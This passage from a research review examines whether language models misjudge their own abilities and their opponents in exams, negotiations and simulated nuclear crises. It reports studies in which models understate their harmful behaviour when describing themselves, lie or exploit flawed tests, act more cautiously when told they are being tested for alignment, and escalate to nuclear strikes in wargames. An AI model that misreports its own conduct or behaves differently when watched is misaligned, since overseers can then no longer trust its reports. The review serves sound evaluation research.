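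Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Without seeing the answers, Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate. But Llama got 78.3% of the exam right, so a predictor that always said "right" would have done about as well as either. AUROC is more useful here, because that predictor would score only 0.5:

| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC with the answer |
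|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both its own results and Llama's better than Llama did, so general ability mattered more than self-knowledge. Self-knowledge may still have helped slightly when the predictors saw only the question, since Qwen led Llama by 0.031 when predicting itself and by only 0.006 when predicting Llama. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's answers than on its own. We would expect this reversal if a model tends to believe its own mistakes, as many judges do. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same reversal, but the differences are small and could be noise.

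Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight different models. It predicted its own results better than a version trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835. In a version that saw only the chosen option, removing the name of the model being predicted lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The name mattered much less here than in the benchmark forecasts, which depended almost entirely on it. Those forecasts were about which system is stronger, whereas these predictions are about which questions a system gets right, and systems tend to get the same questions wrong.

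That overlap could hide self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Another model can therefore predict most results from question difficulty alone. The researchers predicted correctness from the numerical patterns inside each of three small models, then looked only at questions where one model in a pair was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own patterns predicted its results about 5% better than another model's patterns did, but in maths they had no advantage.

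Questions that only one side gets right decide a contest, so modest self-knowledge could be useful on those questions. But the researchers had to extract it with a separately trained classifier, and a model may not use it when stating its odds of winning.

Models' descriptions of their own behaviour contain even less information specific to them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, lie or exploit a flawed test. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and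 the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better self-knowledge. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Access to their own written reasoning may give models some of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. Explaining an answer already given may be easier than predicting an overall rate of behaviour.

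In Blandfort and Pawar's study, naming the model added little information to the predictions but made them more flattering. Models predicted higher exam scores for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. They also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 when they saw the test questions. A strong model might be justified in predicting higher exam scores for itself, but the lower predictions of harm are harder to justify, because the models' direct self-reports understated their measured harmful behaviour by 19 points on average.

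## What do model negotiators expect from a deal, and what do they get?

A negotiator's self-assessment matters most when the alternative to a deal is a contest, such as a court case, a strike or a war. Each side compares offers with what it expects to get by fighting. If both sides overrate their chances of winning, they may reject every possible compromise, even though fighting will leave them worse off on average.

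### When does overconfidence block a deal?

Suppose two sides dispute 100 units. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 10 units by fighting. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they expect to receive.

The debaters described earlier began by rating their chance of winning at about 73%. If each side in this dispute is that confident, each expects 0.73 × 100 − 10 = 63 from fighting and will reject anything less. Their demands add up to 126, so no split of 100 units can satisfy both. If each side instead puts its chance of winning at 55%, each demands at least 45, and any split that gives the first side between 45 and 55 will satisfy both.

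| Each side's expected chance of winning | Least each side will accept | Range of acceptable splits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 55% | 45 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 (only an even split works) |
| 73% | 63 | None |

In general, let S be the stake, p₁ and p₂ the two sides' expected chances of winning, and c₁ and c₂ their costs of fighting. A deal is possible only if the least that each side will accept fits within the stake:

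(p₁S − c₁) + (p₂S − c₂) ≤ S

Dividing by S and rearranging gives

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ (c₁ + c₂) / S

The two sides can therefore still agree when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1, as long as the excess is no larger than the total cost of fighting divided by the stake, which is 0.20 in the example. If both sides expect to win 73% of the time, the excess is 0.46, so fighting would have to cost each of them at least 23 before they could agree.

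Mild overconfidence can even improve a negotiator's result. If one side expects to win 65% of the time and the other 50%, the first demands at least 55 and the second at least 40. They can still agree, but the first side will get between 55 and 60, whereas accurate estimates would have allowed anything from 40 to 60. A good result therefore doesn't prove that a negotiator's expectations were accurate.

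A deal can also fail without overconfidence, since two sides with accurate expectations may each hold out for a larger share until time runs out. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that Bayesian agents, programs that choose offers by calculating probabilities, earned the most in a trading game but also faced frequent rejections.

Inflated expectations seem to block deals between people. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to be plaintiffs or defendants in a damages case. Both sides read the same evidence and earned a bonus for predicting the judge's award accurately, yet plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. When people knew their role before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

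Neale and Bazerman studied final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator must choose one side's last offer. On average, negotiators gave their own offer well over a 50% chance of being chosen. In a 1985 experiment, the researchers found that overconfident negotiators conceded less and got worse results than realistic ones.

### Has anyone asked models what they expect?

No published experiment appears to have asked model negotiators to predict the price, the chance of agreement or their fallback result before bargaining, and then compared those predictions with what happened.

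Most existing experiments also prevent models from overrating their alternative to a deal, because the prompt specifies exactly what each model will get without one. For example, a model may know that it can buy a bag of rice elsewhere for $2. It can still misjudge how much the other side will concede.

A direct test would give two models a sum to divide and make them play a game for it if they failed to agree. Before bargaining, each model would privately state its chance of winning the game and the smallest share it would accept. If overconfidence prevents deals, pairs whose stated chances add up to more should fail to agree more often. Playing the game after every negotiation, even when the models reached a deal, would show whether the stated chances were accurate.

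### How often do negotiations fail?

Model negotiators usually reach agreement, which suggests that they don't greatly overestimate what the other side will concede. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts, and 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations ended in agreement. In *PieArena* (2026), nine models negotiated deals with several issues, and their agreement rates ranged from 91% to 98%.

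*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had models run a simulated business and buy from suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. In 72 of those, the model rejected the last offer, perhaps because it expected too much or because the offer was poor. The count leaves out the 10.9% of negotiations that models began and never returned to, so the real failure rate may be higher.

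The models could have started with unrealistic expectations and still reached agreement at high rates. A model that expects too much can lower its demands after a few refusals, and even a demanding negotiator will usually find a deal when the range of acceptable prices is wide. But any optimism the models had was rarely strong and persistent enough to prevent agreement.

### Are tough opening offers a sign of optimism?

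*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models trade everyday goods with copies of themselves. The buyer and seller each named a price at the same time, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew its opponent's exact limit, while the opponent knew only a range containing the first side's limit.

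The side with less information opened beyond its opponent's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials. A negotiator with accurate beliefs could do the same, so this isn't clear evidence of optimism. For the bag of rice, the seller's minimum was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. A buyer that always opened at $1.50, a third of the way up that range, would be below the seller's minimum two-thirds of the time. It could know this and plan to raise its offer later. The models did move from their opening offers, since at least 97.5% of trials ended in a deal for every model and information condition.

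Tough openings also worked. The table shows how much of the available gain the less informed side captured, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Model | Buyer who didn't know the seller's limit | Seller who didn't know the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Models that knew their opponent's limit opened more softly and settled for 28% to 42% of the gain, whereas standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will do better because it can push the price close to that limit. A negotiator that overrated its position would be unlikely to give up so much while holding the better information. However, every match was between copies of one model, and the smaller Qwen3-8B didn't show the pattern before further training.

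Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its own profit. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals with itself than the untrained model did, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. The researchers didn't record the trained model's expectations, so it's unclear whether it expected its opponent to give in or had simply learned to make tough offers.

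### How well do models judge the other side's limit?

Models' expectations during bargaining are easier to study with a simulated opponent, because researchers know its price limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in TERMS-Bench, a test they introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Thirteen models each negotiated prices 1,800 times. The opponent's price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden, and the models reported their estimates of all three as they bargained. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

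The table gives results for seven of the models. The first two columns of figures cover negotiations in which a deal was possible. Belief error is the average error across the three estimates, and lower is better.

| Model | Deals reached | Share of the bargaining range gained | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 0.271 |
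| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 |

Accurate beliefs about an opponent didn't guarantee good results. Grok 4.20's beliefs were the most accurate of all 13 models, but it gained less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose beliefs were the least accurate. The stronger models' beliefs didn't improve over ten rounds, and some became less accurate, mainly about the opponent's stance. Belief error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so it can't show whether the models were optimistic.

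Another experiment counts against excessive hopes as the explanation for GPT-4o-mini's many failed deals. Zhang and colleagues told models the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance, then compared their results with those of a nearly optimal strategy. About 98% of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall remained, so false beliefs about the opponent can't have been the main problem. When models ran a simulated trading business in a related test, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

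Claude Opus 4.7 responded very differently. Its shortfall disappeared when it knew the opponent's true details, but giving it the correct probabilities for those details closed only 1% of the gap. It seems to have had trouble choosing offers under uncertainty, even when it had accurate probabilities.

All 13 models gained less when the opponent's messages revealed its stance than when they didn't, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the bargaining range. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to models conceding too much when the opponent sounds friendly. But when no price was acceptable to both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal in 600 attempts.

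### Which way do the errors go?

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models from two families hold 160 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues. Afterward, a model read each transcript from each side's position and estimated the other side's priorities and the lowest score it would accept. It identified the top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its estimates of the lowest acceptable score were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

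Li and colleagues report only the size of that error, but another of their results suggests its direction. Describing the other negotiator as senior rather than junior raised the estimated limit by 1.10 points and increased the average error by 1.09. The two numbers would be this close only if nearly all the estimates that moved were already too high. The true limits were about 30 points, so the typical estimate was probably above 50. The model seems to have greatly overestimated how much the other side needed.

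A negotiator with that belief would concede too much, the opposite of what would be expected from a negotiator overconfident about its position. The evidence is limited because a single model made all the estimates, and did so after the deals were done.

The reader's own interests also affected its estimates. When it read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own stake, it identified the other side's top priority 66.6% of the time if their priorities were the same and 51.6% of the time if they were different. This resembles Moore and Healy's account of how people judge others they know little about.

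On average, the model wasn't overconfident about these estimates. Across all tests of this kind, its confidence averaged about 53%, and it identified the top priority about 54% of the time. But its confidence averaged 53.7% when it was right and 52.0% when it was wrong, so it was almost useless for telling good estimates from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the model gave one confidence rating for its whole set of estimates.

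### Why does knowing the other side's wishes help so little?

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could benefit from information about the other side's preferences. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each side valued the terms differently. Neither side, one side or both received a ranked list of the other's preferences, with 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 means a result no better than walking away, and 1 means the ideal result.

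| Who received the other side's preferences | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller more information helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the seller's loss and the extra failed deals could be. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed deal counts as zero, informing the seller leaves the buyer's score almost unchanged, at about 0.56, and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

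The informed models had the other side's preferences listed in their prompts. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the preferences that informed buyers had attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct. Even models without the list did better than chance.

The model negotiators failed to ask for enough in return for their concessions. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to move theirs away from what they thought the seller wanted. A good seller would give up a preferred car model only for a higher price. But when sellers gave up their preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers gave up theirs.

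The first price mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. An opening offer can therefore determine the result without showing what either side expected.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Deals came no closer to being efficient, where an efficient deal is one that neither side could improve on without leaving the other worse off. Among informed pairs, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

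### Do models respond to a stronger position?

A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should expect a better price than one who is desperate to sell. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested this by having four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given this task had typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Several of the models, when acting as sellers, had revealed their minimum early in the talks, against their instructions.

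The researchers then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. The table shows median prices when the models also had details about the house and its neighbourhood:

| Model | Seller in a strong position | Seller in a weak position | Buyer in a strong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
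| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 |

With o4-mini, sellers in a weak bargaining position did better than those in a strong one, and buyers in a strong position often paid their maximum. These prices suggest that the models took little account of bargaining power. Overconfidence could explain why some weak sellers opened at $235,000, but it doesn't fit the buyers' results, because a model that overrated its position as a seller would also overrate it as a buyer.

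These models are old and small, and newer ones avoid at least the worst mistakes. Liang and Xu found that the weakest of their nine models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

All nine models were slow to agree, possibly because they expected too much and held out for it. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost 21% to 34% of the available value to the delay. But the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and reached more valuable agreements before subtracting the loss from delay, which Liang and Xu interpret as a search for better contracts. Asking each model in every round what terms it expected to end up with would help distinguish between the two explanations.

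## Do models misjudge themselves and their opponents in simulated crises?

Political scientists have long suspected that overconfident leaders cause wars. *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2006) tested this idea with a game in which people led fictional countries in a dispute. Before playing, participants predicted how they would rank among the players. On average they placed themselves too high, and those who overrated themselves most were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident and more aggressive than women, so some other difference between the sexes might explain part of the link.

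No crisis simulation with language models appears to have recorded expectations of success in this way. The most detailed one, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), asked models to predict their opponents' moves but not their own chance of winning. It is therefore better evidence of how models judge opponents than of whether they overrate themselves.

### How does Payne's simulation work?

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. A player won outright by taking a 5-point lead in territory. Otherwise, whoever was ahead when time ran out won.

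On each turn, each model completes three steps without seeing the other's current move. First, it rates its own ability to forecast, to judge whether its opponent is honest, and to reason about its own thinking. It also rates its opponent on the same kinds of ability. Next, it predicts the opponent's action and gives its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from that intention.

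Each of the 30 possible actions has a number, from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The models see verbal descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory, and a bigger gap generally brings a bigger gain. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that makes them more extreme, and only the player who suffers the accident knows it was one.

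### How accurate were the forecasts?

| Forecaster | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The main text presents the average errors as results from open-ended games, which had no deadline, but an appendix says they cover the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because it reports about 650 forecasts, and two players forecasting on each of the tournament's 329 turns would make 658.

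A positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 underestimated their aggression, while Gemini overestimated it by slightly more. The three models' biases average less than 2 points when weighted by the number of forecasts, so the models had no shared tendency to underestimate aggression. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three, but this averages only the forecasts that were too low, so it would be positive for any forecaster that ever underestimated aggression.

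The scale makes some mistakes look much larger than others. All the conventional actions fall between 3 and 100, while the nuclear ones run from 125 to 1,000. If a model predicts limited sanctions (20) and its opponent launches a ground advance (70), the forecast still counts as within 50 points, but confusing the two most extreme nuclear threats counts as a 100-point error.

A model with cautious opponents can therefore achieve a low average error more easily. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and supplied 80 of the model's roughly 280 forecasts. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). If GPT-5.2's errors in that game averaged 30 points, its errors in the other games averaged about 124, well above the published overall average of 97.

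A model can underestimate an opponent's aggression without expecting to win. GPT-5.2 sometimes acknowledged that it was losing while predicting that its opponent would show restraint.

### Why did opponents misread GPT-5.2?

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promises, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, partly because its earlier turns had led opponents to expect restraint.

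In one of these games, Claude led by 3.98 points of territory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear test (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's major cities (850) and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. It predicted an all-out conventional attack (100), but GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725), which an accident then turned into full nuclear war (1,000). Even without the accident, the forecast would have been 625 points too low.

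An average error hides this kind of failure. A model that is wrong by only 20 points on each of 18 turns, and by 625 on the nineteenth turn that decides the game, has an average error of 52, which is lower than that of any of the three models.

Both players knew about the deadline, so each could have considered what a losing opponent might do just before it. In another game that Gemini lost, it recognized that repeated false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but its forecast was still far too low.

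It is harder to show that the deadline itself changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. The four scenarios with deadlines also differed from the three without in other ways, and some had much higher stakes. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

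The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. GPT-5.2 went from no wins in four games to six in eight, but a reversal that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. The change in its actions is more convincing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself.

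A simpler experiment supports the idea that a known end point can change a model's behaviour. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had each of four models play against copies of itself in a game where each side repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing. The first attack ends the game. A side does best if it attacks a peaceful opponent, second best if both stay peaceful, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing.

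Every game lasted at most ten periods. When the models didn't know the length, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew there were exactly ten periods, all 80 did. In the last period, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. A player who expects an attack then has a reason to attack one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. These attacks don't require overconfidence, but an opponent who ignores the end point will fail to predict them.

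### Did the models know how well they could forecast?

The simulation recorded the data needed to compare the models' ratings of their own forecasting with their actual accuracy. Payne points out that researchers can make this comparison and describes GPT-5.2's self-assessments as accurate, but neither the main text nor the appendices report the results. The evidence consists of selected quotations, such as GPT-5.2's statement that it hasn't turned its awareness of uncertainty into better predictions.

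The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. In a record that long, anyone who knows how the games ended can find remarks that look perceptive and others that look foolish. A quotation can show that a model sometimes expresses doubt, but not whether it expresses more doubt when its forecasts are worse.

To find that out, researchers could compare each model's average error on turns when it rated its forecasting highly with its average error on the other turns. They could also calculate an AUROC from the high, medium and low confidence ratings, counting a forecast as correct if it named the exact action. Full calibration would be harder to test, because "high" confidence doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

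The comparison should also account for the level of escalation. If models are more confident early in a game, when both sides use conventional forces and errors are small, their confidence will seem informative even if they can't tell a good forecast from a bad one. Payne has published the full results, so other researchers could run these tests without playing more games.

The self-ratings would still be hard to interpret, because the prompts assign each leader a personality. They describe Alpha's leader as intellectual and cautious, and Beta's as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". The models may have been describing their characters when Claude wrote that its "intellectual approach" might make it overconfident and Gemini wrote that it projected "unpredictable bravado".

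The same problem affects ratings of opponents. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leader as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, a description that closely follows the intelligence briefing on Beta. Payne argues that each model kept its distinctive style when it switched sides. That is evidence of real differences in how the models play, but it doesn't show that their ratings describe the models rather than the assigned leaders.

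### Why did no model make a concession?

Eight of the 30 actions have negative numbers, from a symbolic gesture of restraint (−5) to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne (2026) calls this perhaps the most alarming result in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers. An overconfident player might well refuse to concede because it expects to win, but so might a player who expects to lose and has nothing to gain by conceding.

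The rules gave models little reason to concede. Territory went to the side that escalated further, and lives saved didn't count towards victory. In the disputes in the previous section, fighting harmed both sides, so both could gain from a deal. Here, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. At a deadline, a narrow defeat counted the same as a heavy one, so a player that cared only about winning should escalate even if that gave it a 5% chance and conceding gave it none.

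GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It noted that it was behind, that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, and that the alternative was certain defeat. It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The strike was a desperate gamble, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was optimistic.

The scenarios also described backing down as disastrous. In one, any appearance of weakness would cause allies to defect, and in another, hesitation would mean annihilation. A model that accepted these descriptions would avoid concessions regardless of how it rated its chances.

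The claim that models never conceded also depends on how Payne numbered the actions. Models chose "Return to Start Line", which withdraws all forces to their positions before the crisis, in 45 decisions (6.9%). It doesn't count as a concession because its number is 0, whereas proposing a ceasefire does because its number is −15. The models saw only the actions' descriptions, not their numbers, so some may have regarded a full return to the starting positions as the bigger concession.

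In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) varied the objectives of AI players leading two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear strikes.

This suggests that the objectives people assign to models may matter more than any general tendency of models to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's simulation explains the restraint in their first two versions.

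### Has any simulation asked models for their chance of victory?

No study appears to have asked the models in a simulated crisis whether they expected to win. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, found that all five models it tested escalated conflicts in simulated wargames. It scored the models' actions, which don't reveal whether the models expected to win.

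In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin told 20 models whether a war had a low or high probability of success, and varied four other factors, including civilian casualties. The models then rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. If models respond the same way to their own estimates, those that overrate their chances will be more willing to attack. But Chupilkin supplied the probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether models overrate their chances.

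Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, had models estimate the chance of military success as outside analysts. Four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed invented data about a possible conflict in 2028, in which the attacker's true chance of decisive success was always 58%. The agents were most likely to conclude that the chance was above 50% when the data supposedly described Turkey attacking Cyprus, and least likely when the same data supposedly described China attacking Taiwan. When the countries were unnamed, the result was in between.

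These differences matched the agents' earlier opinions about which attack was more likely to succeed, so the country names affected how they read the evidence. To test for overconfidence, researchers could keep the countries unnamed and tell each agent that it leads the attacking side, leads the defending side, or is neutral. If attackers gave higher estimates than neutral agents and defenders gave lower ones, the assigned role would be distorting their judgment.

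Payne's game could test this more directly if each side privately stated its chance of winning before the first turn. Every game had a winner, so the two estimates should add up to 1 on average. If the sums varied about as much as those in the card game described earlier, 21 games would give a margin of error of about 0.15. That is small enough to detect an excess as large as the 0.46 in the debates between different models, but too large to rank the three models reliably.

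Fixed rules decide the winner in Payne's simulation, but a language model may act as referee in more open-ended wargames. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that model-written text can then determine both a player's actions and their results. If the referee is too optimistic, it could let a player's unrealistic plan succeed.

Fictional stakes are harder to deal with. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, their average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell in all 20 models, and the probability of success influenced their answers less. A model that treats a simulation as a safety test might therefore give different odds, or act on them differently, than it would when advising a government in a real crisis.

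## Does training make models inflate themselves or deflate their opponents?

Post-training could make a model overestimate its chance of winning by making it overrate itself or underrate its opponent. Several studies compare models before and after a stage of post-training, and most find that it can make models too sure of their own answers. None of the studies had a model rate an opponent, so they don't show whether post-training makes models underrate opponents.

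### How does post-training change confidence?

Pretraining tends to make base models well calibrated. The less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next, the larger its penalty. If it gives 90% to continuations that turn out right only 70% of the time, it can reduce its average penalty by lowering that figure, so training pushes its probabilities towards the real frequencies. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints this result.

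Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether post-training itself does this or whether the chat format is to blame. That format uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. They compared six open-weight models before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The table shows expected calibration error:

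| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average error in the models' probabilities rose from 0.062 to 0.220, and about five-sixths of that increase occurred even without the chat format. But their accuracy on the exam improved by about 5 percentage points.

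These figures cover all four options, not just the one the model chose. The four probabilities should add up to about 100%, so their average is about 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. The models' error is therefore overprecision. Their probabilities became too close to 100% for the favourite and to 0% for the rest, but didn't rise on average.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state a percentage for each option, the base models were already badly calibrated, with an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. Almost two-thirds of the final error was therefore present before post-training, perhaps because base models are poor at following a request for a percentage. A model can be well calibrated when predicting text but still badly calibrated when describing its own answers.

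In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied answers written out in words. They asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens the model had given an average probability of at least 95%. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often answers at or above that threshold were wrong.

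| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share of near-certain answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that these errors became 10 to 35 times more common. But the post-trained models were also near-certain of many more correct answers. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose 3- to 10-fold, which is still a large deterioration. Unlike on MMLU, accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, and whatever caused that drop may have caused some of the extra errors.

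Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models rather than to the chat format, but their counts don't support this for every model. In a separate comparison, a Llama model's near-certain errors rose from 18 to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it, so about 15% of the increase remained without the format. That share was about a third for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. The chat format seems to matter more for written answers than for multiple-choice letters.

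Post-training also made inconsistency less useful for detecting errors. When a base model gave inconsistent answers to the same question, it was more likely to be wrong, and this signal had an AUROC of 0.78. In post-trained models the AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance, because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

### Do models trust an answer more when it is their own?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested for ownership bias. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the model's earlier message or in the user's. The model then judged how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this for every option, so the model's "own" answer was often one it wouldn't have chosen.

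The three measures of confidence were the probability the model gave the word "true" when asked if the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high", converted to a number. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were in answers presented as their own.

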